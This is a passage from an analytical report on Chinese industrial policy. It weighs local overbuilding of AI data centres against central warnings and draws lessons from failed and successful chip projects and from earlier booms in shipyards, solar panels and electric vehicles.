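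A day later the business outlet Yicai discussed the article in an editorial, *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026). It concludes that the root of the glut is local governments' interest in tax revenue and GDP, not the technology cycle. Fast-ageing chips and a shift in demand from training models to running them could also explain the glut, but the editorial argues that commercial investors face the same risks and allow for them, for example by writing off their equipment faster. Local state investment companies instead treated data centres like toll roads, a mature kind of infrastructure that brings in steady rent and can safely carry debt.

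The editorial's argument fits the research on what local officials gain from projects, and it explains the idle centres of local state owners. It doesn't explain the losses of small private operators, which 经济日报's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), a commentary in a state-run economic newspaper, attributes partly to poor technical skills. At one centre, utilisation rose above 80% only after engineers from the chip's manufacturer came on site to tune the system. The editorial also doesn't mention Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips. It is persuasive about where and how local governments built, but less convincing about why so many of the machines were hard to use.

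### Two readings of the warnings

One reading of the warnings is that local building is not part of national strategy. Beijing announced a programme for a few hubs, local governments used it as a pretext for their own projects, and the leadership has been trying to rein them in since 2024. An analyst who accepts this reading should disregard most local data centres when judging what Beijing wants.

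The other reading is that the leadership wants the computing power but objects to duplication. It would want fewer, larger centres with better chips, in places with cheap electricity and good connections. The warnings would then be part of the strategy for building computing power.

Both readings predict speeches against waste, so more speeches can't decide between them. They differ on what happens to projects.

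| What to check | If local building isn't national strategy | If only duplication is the problem | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projects officials stop | Large ones too, including some in hubs | Small ones, mostly outside hubs | The 2025 ban covers small projects; there seems to be no public list of refusals |
| What happens to weak centres | They close and nothing replaces them | Their owners merge or upgrade them | The rules favour merging; there seems to be no published total |
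| Where approved capacity goes | Little new capacity anywhere | To the hubs | The hubs have over 80% of AI capacity |
| What central planners expect | Slower growth | Fast growth | Fast growth |

The evidence on planning is the clearest. In early November, about three weeks after Xi's visit, a National Energy Administration official said that computing would use 800 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 6% of the national total, according to 人民日报海外版's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). That is more than the roughly 700 billion that a research institute under the industry ministry had projected in its high-growth scenario. The central state telecom companies, whose leaders the centre appoints, were also spending more. China Mobile put 15.6 billion yuan into its computing network in the first half of 2026, up from 9.1 billion a year earlier.

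Central policy on location is consistent with this. In November 2025 the NDRC repeated that developers should in principle put new large facilities in the hub clusters, and it made energy-saving upgrades of computing facilities a priority for central budget money (中国能源报, 2025). The hubs already have more than 80% of the AI computing capacity, according to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026). Trivium China asks whether Inner Mongolia's plan to invest 731.1 billion yuan in computing will conflict with the orders against overbuilding. Projects already in operation make up only 7.46% of that investment. The plan need not conflict with the orders, because Inner Mongolia is a hub and the orders direct capacity there.

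The hubs' 80% share is less impressive than it sounds, because companies would have built around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou anyway, and a project can be in a hub region but outside its clusters. The computing park announced for a barren island in Shatian is in Guangdong, so it may well count towards that share, though it looks more like the local enthusiasm that Xi complained about.

On balance, the second reading fits the national total better, although the first fits many individual projects. An analyst using the total as evidence of intent should first exclude the capacity outside the hubs, which is less than a fifth of the total, and then local state companies' low-end centres inside the hubs. That leaves most of the computing power but a much smaller share of the 500 buildings.

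Even if Beijing supports the building despite its warnings, its goal isn't necessarily frontier AI. Jiang presented the six networks both as a way to raise domestic demand and as a strategic foundation for the country. A leadership that wanted to support a weak economy would also want construction to be useful, and would also tell officials to stop copying one another. The requirements to use Chinese chips are better evidence of a technological goal, since a programme meant only as stimulus wouldn't need them.

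### Whether the warnings changed behaviour

Official figures show roughly how fast capacity grew before and after the warnings. The figures below for March, June and September 2025 are calculated from growth rates that officials published a year later.

| End of | AI computing capacity (million petaflops) | Growth over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.75 | – |
| June 2025 | 0.79 | 5% |
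| September 2025 | 1.05 | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1.59 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1.88 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 2.19 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2.59 | 19% |

Neither the near standstill in the spring of 2025 nor the jump in the second half of the year is good evidence about the warnings. The NDRC's review is unlikely to have caused the standstill, because it applied to projects planned after 20 March, and hardly any of those could have opened by June. The jump may be partly due to better counting, since the survey gave officials a fuller record of what existed.

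Capacity more than tripled in the 15 months after June 2025, a period that began just before Xi's question. If he wanted to stop the growth, he failed. He may instead have wanted better projects, but total capacity can't show whether he got them.

Other evidence suggests that the controls were loose. Cancellations rose from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months before July 2025, but most of those months came before the review, and Reuters links the cancellations to local governments' own doubts about returns. State buyers invested 12.4 billion yuan in 2025 up to July, most of it in Xinjiang, which isn't one of the eight hubs. In July 2026, a year after Xi's question, Chen still found a nationwide scramble in which some big cities were losing projects to towns and counties. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) reports that expansion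 was accelerating in November, after the Ulanqab visit.

The warnings are evidence of weak enforcement. The commentary in 经济日报 recommends that new centres have agreements with buyers before they are approved, which the NDRC reportedly planned to require 18 months earlier. Study Times calls for tighter control outside the hubs, where the July 2024 plan had already discouraged large projects. Writers close to the government would have less reason to propose these measures if officials had been applying them consistently.

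Yuzhong, a central district of Chongqing, shows how a local government can keep supporting construction without openly defying Beijing. In June 2025, during the national review, its leaders offered companies up to 2 million yuan each for building computing facilities, under *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025). In late August, the month after Xi's question, they issued a three-year plan for a "computing economy", 重庆市渝中区人民政府办公室's *渝中区算力经济发展三年行动计划（2025—2027年）* (2025). Chongqing belongs to a national hub, and 2 million yuan is a tiny part of the cost of a data centre, so the district broke no obvious rule and its leaders could reasonably have thought that Xi meant other places.

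Xi's instruction to act according to local conditions names no province, so most local leaders can think it supports building in their own area. Nearly every city can point to some advantage, such as cheap power, a cool climate or a nearby market. State media make the decision to build easier by printing encouragement and caution together. In May 2026, *走出算力产业发展误区*, another article in 经济日报, urged western regions to seize a rare opportunity and speed up their computing plans, then told them not to rush in. A rule that lists the permitted clusters leaves less room for interpretation, provided that someone rejects projects outside them.

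There are signs that cities are adapting. A draft plan that Chongqing's municipal government released for comment in 2025, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, sets a target of raising the AI computing that the city's hub *schedules* from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 110,000 in 2027. The plan also proposes bringing in computing power from Xinjiang, so the city may be able to meet part of the target with machines that already exist elsewhere. Officials could then still report a large total without building new facilities to supply all of it.

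National totals can't show whether growth would have been faster without the warnings. A better test would track the projects the warnings targeted, which are new centres outside the hubs, paid for by local state companies and planned after 20 March 2025. If their number fell while building in the hubs continued, the controls probably worked. The NDRC's survey collected much of the baseline data this test needs, including the number of chips at each site, but the site-by-site results don't appear to be public.

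## Learn from failed semiconductor projects

Most of China's AI data centres are too new to show how they will turn out. The country's semiconductor boom, which took off after the central government set up the Big Fund in 2014, is old enough to have produced both abandoned building sites and some of the world's largest chipmakers. An analyst can review what observers could see when each project began and check which conclusions proved correct.

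### Wuhan Hongxin, from founding to closure

The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC). A private Beijing company and the government of Wuhan's Dongxihu district founded it in November 2017. It planned to make 14-nanometre processors and later more advanced 7-nanometre ones. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) gives the planned investment as 128 billion yuan, with 52 billion for the first stage and 76 billion for the second.

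Very little of this was firm. The private company was to pay 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of HSMC, and the district 200 million for the other 10%. The district paid its share, but the private company, which was four days old when it co-founded HSMC, never paid.

Most of what outsiders know about the founders comes from an investigation by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which concluded that HSMC was a fraud. *Out of bargaining chips* (Gan) gives a short English version of it and *Billion Dollar Heist* (Boyd, 2021) a longer one, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to 36Kr, the man behind the project called himself Cao Shan and claimed to be a vice-president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's biggest contract chipmaker. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only a primary school education. Li Xueyan, who later chaired HSMC, had sold liquor and traditional medicine and run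 a restaurant.

Cao had already pitched Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing without success. Dongxihu had more reason to listen because its leaders wanted a chip industry like that of a rival district across the city, which had attracted Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a successful memory chipmaker. When an employee asked Cao why he didn't start with easier chips, he answered that a 65-nanometre project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion. If 36Kr's account is right, the headline investment reflected the ambition of the sales pitch.

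HSMC began to look credible in 2019, when it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research and development at TSMC, as chief executive. Two former engineers told the South China Morning Post, in *China's semiconductors* (2021), that they had joined mainly because of him. Chiang's reputation also helped HSMC buy a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. HSMC celebrated the machine's arrival in December 2019. A month later it pledged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan.

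Local officials said that no other machine in mainland China could make 7-nanometre chips. But an industry source told Caixin that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had about ten such machines, according to *Wuhan’s Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn’t as Special* (2020).

By the time of the ceremony, construction had nearly stopped. A court had frozen 220,000 square metres of HSMC's land in November after a contractor sued over unpaid bills. In January 2020 building workers stormed the district government's offices to demand 50 million yuan in wages. By that autumn HSMC owed three contractors about 756 million yuan, according to *No experience, no technology, no talent* (2021), an article in the Hong Kong student newspaper The Young Reporter that draws on company filings and court records. Engineers also found that the factory's floor wasn't level and that its ceiling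 was too low for the lithography machine.

Chiang resigned in June 2020. In late July the district government reported a "huge funding gap" and blamed the pandemic's effect on capital markets, although the contractors' troubles had started well before the pandemic. Officials deleted the report after local media picked it up (TechNode, 2020). The district took over HSMC that November. In February 2021 the company, which had never made a chip, told its remaining employees, just over 240 people, to resign.

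### How much money went in

Yang (2020), in *$18.5 Billion Wuhan Chip Plant in Danger of Stalling*, reports that 112.3 billion of HSMC's 128 billion yuan had not arrived, according to the district's own report, which leaves 15.7 billion. Some accounts treat the whole 128 billion as money lost. Peng, in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?*, writes that it "vanished", then concedes that it is unclear how much of it ever arrived. The China Project's *How China’s would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* (2020) says HSMC attracted 128 billion yuan of investment and subsidies.

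| Figure | Yuan | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | 128bn | 100% |
| Plan minus the shortfall, July 2020 | 15.7bn | 12% |
| Investment in the city planners' records, end of 2019 | 15.3bn | 12% |
| District government's later payments, by March 2019 | About 8bn | 6% |
| District's founding stake | 0.2bn | 0.2% |
| Private owner's founding stake | 0 | 0% |

Even 15.7 billion yuan may be too high. 36Kr calculated that if HSMC had really received 15.3 billion yuan, it should have had about 12.4 billion left after paying for construction and salaries, but in July 2020 it had little more than 10 million. Either somebody took billions of yuan, or officials had recorded more investment than HSMC received.

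36Kr suspected the managers and found payments to firms connected to them. One was a training company run by Li's brother, whose engineers earned 150,000–300,000 yuan a month. Those salaries are far too low to explain the gap, since even a hundred engineers on the top salary would have cost only 720 million yuan over two years. The possibility that the investment was overstated therefore deserves more attention than it has had. A district benefits from reporting that a large project is under way, and the larger estimates all seem to come from local government records.

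HSMC thus received at most about 15.7 billion yuan. Most of the traced money came from the district. The district's takeover company later paid in 2 billion yuan of capital, according to The Young Reporter. This equals HSMC's entire registered capital, so local taxpayers may also have covered the founders' missing 1.8 billion.

### Why national funding never reached it

HSMC could not apply for central government money because it had not finished acquiring land or completed an environmental assessment for its second stage. The court order freezing its land probably made applying harder. As far as the public record shows, Beijing's chip funds therefore put no money into the 128 billion yuan plan.

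HSMC lacked the required paperwork, which a better organised fraud might have produced, so its failure to get the larger pot of money doesn't show that Beijing had seen through the founders. Still, the requirement made HSMC prove something before it could receive that money, whereas the district had paid on the basis of promises.

In 2018, an observer could easily have mistaken HSMC for a 128 billion yuan effort by Beijing to catch up with TSMC. Xi Jinping was known to want China to rely less on foreign chips, and Hubei, the province around Wuhan, had named HSMC a key construction project. The observer would have been wrong about how much was being spent, who was paying and how likely the project was to produce any chips.

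The size of the claimed investment should have raised doubts even then. The Big Fund had raised 138.7 billion yuan for the whole country in its first phase, and a single district was claiming nearly as much for one factory. Company records showed registered capital of only 2 billion yuan. The project did support a more modest conclusion, that local officials understood Beijing's signal about chips and expected to benefit from responding to it.

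### Tacoma, Quanxin and Chengdu

Tacoma's project in Nanjing ran out of money sooner. It launched in 2016 with a planned investment of about $2.8 billion, and the city designated it a major local project. *Ambitious Nanjing Chip Project Faces Capital Strain* (Shan, Luo and Han, 2019) reports that the city put in 400 million yuan, about 2% of the plan, and that construction stopped in March 2019 because no other investors came. Tacoma went bankrupt in July 2020. The Young Reporter says it left 19 billion yuan in unpaid debts and wages. That is roughly the planned investment converted to yuan, so the newspaper probably mistook it for debt.

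One of the founders of HSMC's private owner set up Quanxin in Jinan in 2019, while HSMC was still hiring in Wuhan. Quanxin reportedly recruited dozens of former TSMC engineers, and The China Project again describes the headline sum, 59.8 billion yuan, as government money that the company had attracted. Quanxin never reached production either. If Jinan's officials had checked, they would have found that the same people had paid nothing into HSMC.

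GlobalFoundries' plant in Chengdu is a useful exception because the American company knew how to make chips. It started the project with the city government in 2017 and closed it in 2020, after the plant had stood idle for almost two years. Yicai's *BYD, Huahong Take On Abandoned Semiconductor Fab Projects in China's Chengdu* puts the investment at about $9.1 billion, while the South China Morning Post calls it a $100 million plant. The larger figure is presumably the planned investment. Huahong, a Chinese chipmaker, later took over the project and began building a new plant beside the old one.

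The announced investment in all four projects depended on money nobody had yet committed. In Wuhan and Nanjing, local governments paid early and then waited for investors who never came. By October 2020, the press had reported that more than ten government-backed chip projects had collapsed in two years. Yet at least 29 cities had secured new ones in the first half of 2020, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights that Boyd cites.

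That month NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei criticised companies with no experience, technology or talent for entering the industry. She said officials who had backed projects with major losses would be held accountable. As with the later warnings about computing, she objected to bad projects without questioning the goal.

### Tsinghua Unigroup, a failure of a different kind

Tsinghua Unigroup belongs in a different category from HSMC and Tacoma. It was a national champion, majority-owned by Tsinghua University, and it owned businesses that designed and made chips. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, held most of the remaining shares through his own company and had borrowed heavily to buy other companies.

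In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond. The bond was tiny compared with the group's total debts of about 200 billion yuan, but the default showed investors that Beijing would not automatically rescue even a favoured chip company. A court began restructuring the group in 2021. The following year a consortium of investment firms took it over for 60 billion yuan, and in 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption.

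The authorities let Unigroup's holding company default and its owners lose control, but they kept the factories. The businesses under it carried on, including YMTC, which Unigroup had helped found in 2016 with the Big Fund and investors from Hubei. HSMC, by contrast, had hardly anything worth keeping. An analyst who saw only Unigroup's default might have concluded that Beijing was losing interest in chips.

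### The Big Fund and its scandals

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies and is much better evidence of what the centre wants. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, gives the amounts it raised:

| Phase | Year | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7bn yuan |
| Second | 2019 | 204.1bn yuan |
| Third | 2024 | 344bn yuan |

The third phase was slightly larger than the first two together. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and state banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold stakes. SMIC and YMTC received money from the earlier phases, and the second phase also bought a stake in ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory chipmaker in Hefei.

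In 2022 the party's corruption watchdog announced investigations into the head of the fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024. Two months later news of the third phase came out.

The order of events is stronger evidence of intent than the amount invested. By 2024 the leadership knew that dozens of cities had wasted money on chips, that its best-known chip group had defaulted and that investigators were pursuing the people who ran its own chip fund. If it had supported chips only for show, these failures gave it a good excuse to let the fund shrink, but it chose to raise more money.

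Two facts weaken this evidence a little. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022, so the leadership may have wanted self-reliance more in 2024 than in 2014. The larger fund is therefore weaker evidence of its earlier intentions. The fund also receives shares for its money, and some have since become very valuable. But nobody could be sure they would in 2024, when CXMT was still losing money, so the fund was taking a real risk.

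### The chipmakers that survived

SMIC, founded in 2000, is much older than the Big Fund. Its most advanced product in 2020 was a 14-nanometre chip. In 2023 it made the 7-nanometre processor in a new Huawei phone, though the United States had put SMIC on a trade blacklist in December 2020. By 2025 it was the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, far behind TSMC. SMIC had more than two decades of experience when it achieved what HSMC had promised.

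YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when a device is switched off. It was the world's third-largest supplier by volume in the second quarter of 2026. In August, China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026) reported Counterpoint Research's estimate of YMTC's share for that quarter as 14%. In October, Kwon's *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (2026) reported the estimate as 16.5%. YMTC ranks only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centres use.

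American restrictions on equipment have not stopped YMTC from improving its chips. It makes the memory cells and the circuits that control them on separate wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut), then bonds the wafers together. This lets it add more layers of memory with the machines it already has. *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company has applied to raise about 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange and wants to be the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027. Kwon gives its long-term goal as a 20% share. Samsung has 25% today, so a 20% share would not put YMTC first, and the 2027 date looks optimistic.

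CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Its global market share reached 10% in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier, according to China Daily's *CXMT sees rising global DRAM market share* (2026). In the first half of the year it made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan, about twice its total losses since its founding in 2016. Much of that profit comes from a worldwide memory shortage. Global DRAM revenue was nearly five times as high as a year earlier, so CXMT's market share is a more reliable measure of its progress than its profit.

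A year earlier, CXMT could have looked like a failure. It had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum HSMC could have received. A new memory company has to spend heavily for years before it can compete, so losing money does not distinguish a serious chipmaker from an empty one.

CXMT also suggests that local projects are not always the wasteful ones. Its most patient backer was the city of Hefei, whose state investors kept buying shares for a decade, including during industry downturns. Hefei was also one of the cities where Cao Shan failed to win backing. Its officials may have judged chip projects better than Dongxihu's did, though they were also lucky that an AI boom made memory scarce just as CXMT could produce it in volume.

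### Reading the evidence in both directions

China's leadership wanted the country to be able to make its own chips and was willing to pay for it, but HSMC was still an almost empty project. An analyst would be wrong to infer from the leadership's intent that HSMC was a substantial project, or to infer from HSMC that the leadership lacked that intent.

Suppose an analyst in 2018 sees a 50% chance that the leadership would make real sacrifices for chips and a 50% chance that it is only praising them. Cities respond to praise too, so a project like HSMC is likely in either case. Say the chance is 90% if the intent is real and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, and the project raises the analyst's confidence in the intent from 50% to only 53%.

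Suppose the analyst starts again from 50% and learns that Beijing has enlarged its national fund after a run of failures and scandals. A committed leadership might do this 60% of the time and an uncommitted one 15%. The ratio is 4, so the analyst's confidence that the leadership is committed rises to 80%. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice would rank the two pieces of evidence in the same order.

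HSMC's collapse should hardly have lowered the analyst's confidence either. Fraudsters go where officials are handing out money, and officials hand out more when the leadership badly wants chips. A dozen failed projects could even accompany stronger intent. The failures are good evidence that local governments vetted projects badly, not that the leadership's intent was weak.

The same caution applies to projects that survived. CXMT's success shows that Hefei made a good investment and that Chinese engineers can make competitive memory, but not that Beijing planned the company or would have paid for its losses. To infer Beijing's intent, the analyst needs to look at the Big Fund's purchases and the central government's willingness to keep raising money.

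### Signs that were visible early

Several facts separated HSMC from the serious chipmakers before it collapsed, and outsiders could have checked most of them:

- **Whether the owners had paid.** HSMC's private owner had not. Company records are public in China, and this was the cheapest check available.
- **What the founders had done before.** HSMC's had never worked in chips. Zhu Yiming, CXMT's chairman, had already founded a successful chip design company.
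- **What the company meant to make first.** Cao said HSMC would make everything from 90-nanometre chips to 7-nanometre ones, a range that no single factory covers. CXMT's first product, in 2019, was a standard type of memory that its rivals had been selling for years.
- **Whether contractors were getting their money.** Lawsuits against HSMC appeared in 2019, well before the district admitted to a problem.
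- **What happened to the equipment.** A chipmaker that is about to start production has little reason to pledge its most important machine while it is still new.

Other signs misled people. HSMC had a famous chief executive, a machine from ASML and, at its peak, more than 2,000 construction workers. It was still at the top of Wuhan's list of key projects in April 2020. ASML's inspectors reportedly called HSMC's engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China. The engineers may well have been that good, but they had no control over the money.

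The useful signs come from a few famous cases, and they are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. GlobalFoundries was an experienced chipmaker, but its Chengdu plant still failed. Any test based on profit would have ruled out CXMT, which had ten years of losses. Payment records are probably the most reliable sign, because an owner who expects the factory to work, or who needs the builders to keep working, has a reason to pay.

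## Learn from earlier booms in solar panels, electric vehicles and ships

Single projects, such as the failed chip plants, can badly mislead an observer, but an industry's total spending may be more informative. Ships, solar panels and electric vehicles each had a rush of local investment and then a glut, and China became the world's largest producer of all three. Enough time has now passed to check what the early spending predicted.

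### Shipyards

In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said that China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015. At the turn of the century China was building less than a tenth of the world's ships. The national five-year plan for 2006–10 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and a separate 2006 plan set targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015 (deadweight is the load a ship can carry). Shipyards met both targets several years early.

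Twelve provinces named shipbuilding as a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006–10, and 16 did so for 2011–15. Only 11 of mainland China's provincial-level units have a coast, so at least five of the 16 were inland. Some of those have yards on the Yangtze, but local enthusiasm had clearly spread beyond the provinces where shipbuilding was an obvious choice. During the boom, more than 30 new yards opened in China each year, compared with one or two in Japan and in South Korea.

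Governments don't publish most of their shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred them from what shipyards did. They used orders and deliveries from yards around the world between 1998 and early 2014, and the accounts of Chinese yards. In their model, every yard decides each quarter how much to build, how much to invest and whether to close, while outsiders decide whether to open a new one. The researchers estimated the costs that would make the yards' choices sensible, allowing for factors such as steel prices, size and location. After 2006, Chinese yards behaved as if their costs had suddenly fallen, and the researchers counted the part of the fall that these factors couldn't explain as a subsidy.

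Suppose a shipyard costs 5 billion yuan to open and will be worth 2.5 billion to its owner. If dozens of people open one anyway, something must be covering about half of the cost. The researchers estimate that government support covered 51–64% of the cost of opening a yard in 2006–08, depending on the province.

| Type of support | Examples | Estimated value, 2006–13 | Share of total | Return if used alone |
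|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, faster licences | 431bn yuan | 69% | 32% |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to buyers | 156bn yuan | 25% | 50% |
| Investment | Low-interest loans, tax breaks on equipment | 37bn yuan | 6% | 74% |
| All together | | 624bn yuan | 100% | 18% |

Each 100 yuan of subsidies added only 18 yuan to the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders, a return of 18%. This combined return is lower than the return on any single type of subsidy because entry subsidies attracted weak shipyards and the other subsidies then kept them in business.

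The 624 billion yuan shouldn't be read as money that governments paid out, because some support, such as a faster licence, is worth a lot to a shipbuilder but costs the government almost nothing. The method would also count as a subsidy any other change that made Chinese shipbuilding cheaper after 2006.

To measure the support's effect on the industry, the researchers ran their model with and without it. In the model, the support raised the number of Chinese yards that opened between 2006 and 2013 from 64 to 143, investment from 33 billion to 80 billion yuan, and China's share of the world market from 29% to 42%. About 70% of the extra output replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. The support raised Chinese yards' profits before investment and entry costs by 153 billion yuan over those years, about a quarter of the support's value.

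Ship prices collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the central government stopped accepting applications for new yards, and from 2013 it directed support to a "White List" of approved ones. State-owned yards benefited from the list. Of the 56 companies on the list that Barwick and colleagues could match to their data, only 31 would have qualified if selection had been based on expected profits. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its 2009 peak.

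Economists still can't say for certain what the shipbuilding expansion was for, and observers had far less evidence when the new yards were opening in 2007. Barwick and colleagues tested the usual justifications and found little support for them. Chinese yards had too little market power to earn the subsidies back from foreign customers, they showed no sign of learning from one another, and shipbuilding used less than 1.5% of the country's steel. Two other purposes fit the evidence better. A larger world fleet made freight cheaper, which raised China's trade by about 5%, or $144 billion a year. Deliveries of naval ships also grew several-fold, mostly from yards that also build commercial ships, though data on naval deliveries are limited.

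### Solar panels

Local governments funded solar manufacturing before the central government had a plan for it. Nahm (2023) argues in *Trailing—or Governing—the Market?* that Beijing responded to local governments more than it guided them. Suntech, the company that made the industry famous, opened its first factory in 2001 with $6 million from the city of Wuxi, which took a 75% stake. Central government research programmes helped attract Chinese scientists home from abroad, but Beijing did not subsidise the use of solar panels in China until 2009. In 2007 Chinese factories made 1.34 GW of panels, while the country installed 0.02 GW.

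Suntech's success set off a rush into solar manufacturing. In *China's Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*, Ball quotes a solar executive who remembers officials in one city after another offering loans and tax exemptions in return for a factory. By the end of 2011, according to Beijing Review (2013), China had more than 500 solar manufacturers, and property developers, dressmakers and food companies were investing in the business.

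The central government named solar a strategic emerging industry in 2010, after the boom was well under way. That made it easier for local officials to arrange loans from state banks. By one estimate, the China Development Bank, which finances national policy, offered $29 billion in credit to the 15 largest wind and solar companies, though such credit lines went mostly unused at first. Solar factories ran at just over 60% of capacity in 2009 and just under 50% in 2011. Even so, Trina Solar, one of the biggest manufacturers, quadrupled its solar cell capacity between 2009 and 2012. When it broke the financial conditions of its loans, state banks waived those conditions.

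European governments had meanwhile cut the subsidies that created most of the demand, and the United States and the European Union were taking action against Chinese panels. In March 2013 Suntech could not repay $541 million of bonds, and it went bankrupt that year. The company suffered from overcapacity, but it had also lost money in an apparent fraud involving $690 million of German bonds, according to Physics Today's *Chinese solar industry continues to suffer* (2013), a summary of reporting by the New York Times.

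LDK Solar, based in the small city of Xinyu, employed 30,000 people at its peak in 2011. Two years later it had about 10,000 workers and $2.8 billion of debt. By then the central government was trying to shrink the industry. The bank regulator had put solar on a list of credit risks, and the China Development Bank's chairman had reportedly promised to lend less to panel makers, according to PV Tech's *Solar shakeout*. But Xinyu's officials were helping LDK seek 2 billion yuan in loans from lenders including the same bank, as Energy Voice reported. ChinaFile's *Shedding Light on the Solar Crisis* describes local officials using public resources to keep companies alive because they didn't want the ones they had backed to fail.

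The central government then rescued the industry by creating demand at home. In 2013 it raised its 2015 target for installed solar power from 21 GW to 35 GW and guaranteed solar farms a price for their electricity. Installed capacity reached 43 GW. As costs fell, the government cut the guaranteed price, reserved some projects for efficient panels and moved to auctions. It still owed renewable power companies so much that the finance ministry had to find another $63 billion in 2022. Nahm sees these policies as a series of repairs to problems that local incentives kept creating.

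Those problems have returned on a much larger scale. Chinese factories can now make nearly twice as many panels a year as the world installs, according to *Powering the AI race* from CKGSB Knowledge, which is published by a Beijing business school. Leading manufacturers expected combined losses of more than 10 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 (Xiao, *Top Chinese PV players’ combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026*, 2026). The central government has removed an export tax rebate, which should force out companies that depended on it (The Star, *Solar policy shift set to shake up industry*, 2026). It is also introducing energy limits and standard cost accounting so that regulators can identify sales below cost (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026). An AI-generated summary attached to the Caixin article puts factory use in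 July at 40–60%, which is at least consistent with capacity of nearly twice world demand.

Solar factories were therefore about as underused in 2026 as in 2011, yet the industry grew enormously in between. During 2021–25, its annual output passed 1 trillion yuan and its exports totalled more than $180 billion, according to People's Daily's *Chinese solar companies seek new engines of growth* (2026). It would have been wrong to conclude from the half-idle factories of 2011 that China's solar industry had no future, and the low use of AI data centres today calls for the same caution.

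### Electric vehicles

The central government led on electric vehicles from the beginning. It started subsidising them in pilot cities in 2009, and a 2012 plan called for total sales of 5 million electric cars and plug-in hybrids by 2020. The stated aims were to save energy, reduce pollution and upgrade the car industry. Many cities added their own subsidies. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* (2026) describes how six large cities also limited number plates for petrol cars through lotteries or auctions, which made electric cars more attractive without a cash payment.

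Some manufacturers found it easier to collect subsidies than to sell vehicles. For certain small electric buses, central and local subsidies together could exceed the cost of building the bus. In September 2016 the finance ministry named five bus makers that had wrongly claimed about 1 billion yuan. The worst offender, Gemsea in Suzhou, had invented paperwork for more than 1,000 buses it had not built. Others had claimed for unfinished vehicles, including some without batteries. Official sales figures from 2015 therefore overstated the number of vehicles built and the demand for them.

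The government responded to the fraud by keeping the programme and tightening its conditions. Vehicles bought by companies had to travel 30,000 kilometres before the government paid the subsidy, and local governments could add no more than half of the central amount. A government that wanted only to report large numbers would have had little reason to pay for use instead of production, so this response is better evidence of intent than the original spending. National cash subsidies ended after 2022, leaving a purchase-tax exemption as the main direct help for buyers.

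Counts of electric vehicle makers are rough because many registered companies never built a car. Bloomberg's widely quoted figures are about 500 registered makers in 2019 and about 100 in 2023. If these are roughly right, about four in five disappeared in four years while sales rose several-fold.

The remaining companies now compete so hard that few earn much. In 2025 the leadership began a campaign against "involution", its term for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. That June, after officials criticised the price war, 17 large carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days. The campaign has not restored profits. The profit margin across the car industry was 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, and September's 1.4% was the lowest monthly figure on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars*.

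Demand has weakened too, so the price war is not the only cause. Gasgoo's *“Golden September, Silver Ten” Vanishes* (2026) reports that carmakers sold 459,000 passenger cars to Chinese customers in the first 11 days of October, 24% fewer than a year earlier. About 61% were new energy vehicles, the Chinese category for electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026), published before the month had ended, gives a similar fall for November.

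Some companies are still growing fast. Leapmotor delivered 111,823 vehicles worldwide in November, 59% more than a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *China’s NEV makers report strong retail sales in November*). But weak brands are slow to disappear. Zhou (2026), in *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"*, gives the example of Changan, which in September merged some of the back offices of two brands but kept both brands. CKGSB Knowledge's *Price wars and survival* estimates that Chinese new energy vehicles now have 61% of the global market.

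### What the early spending predicted

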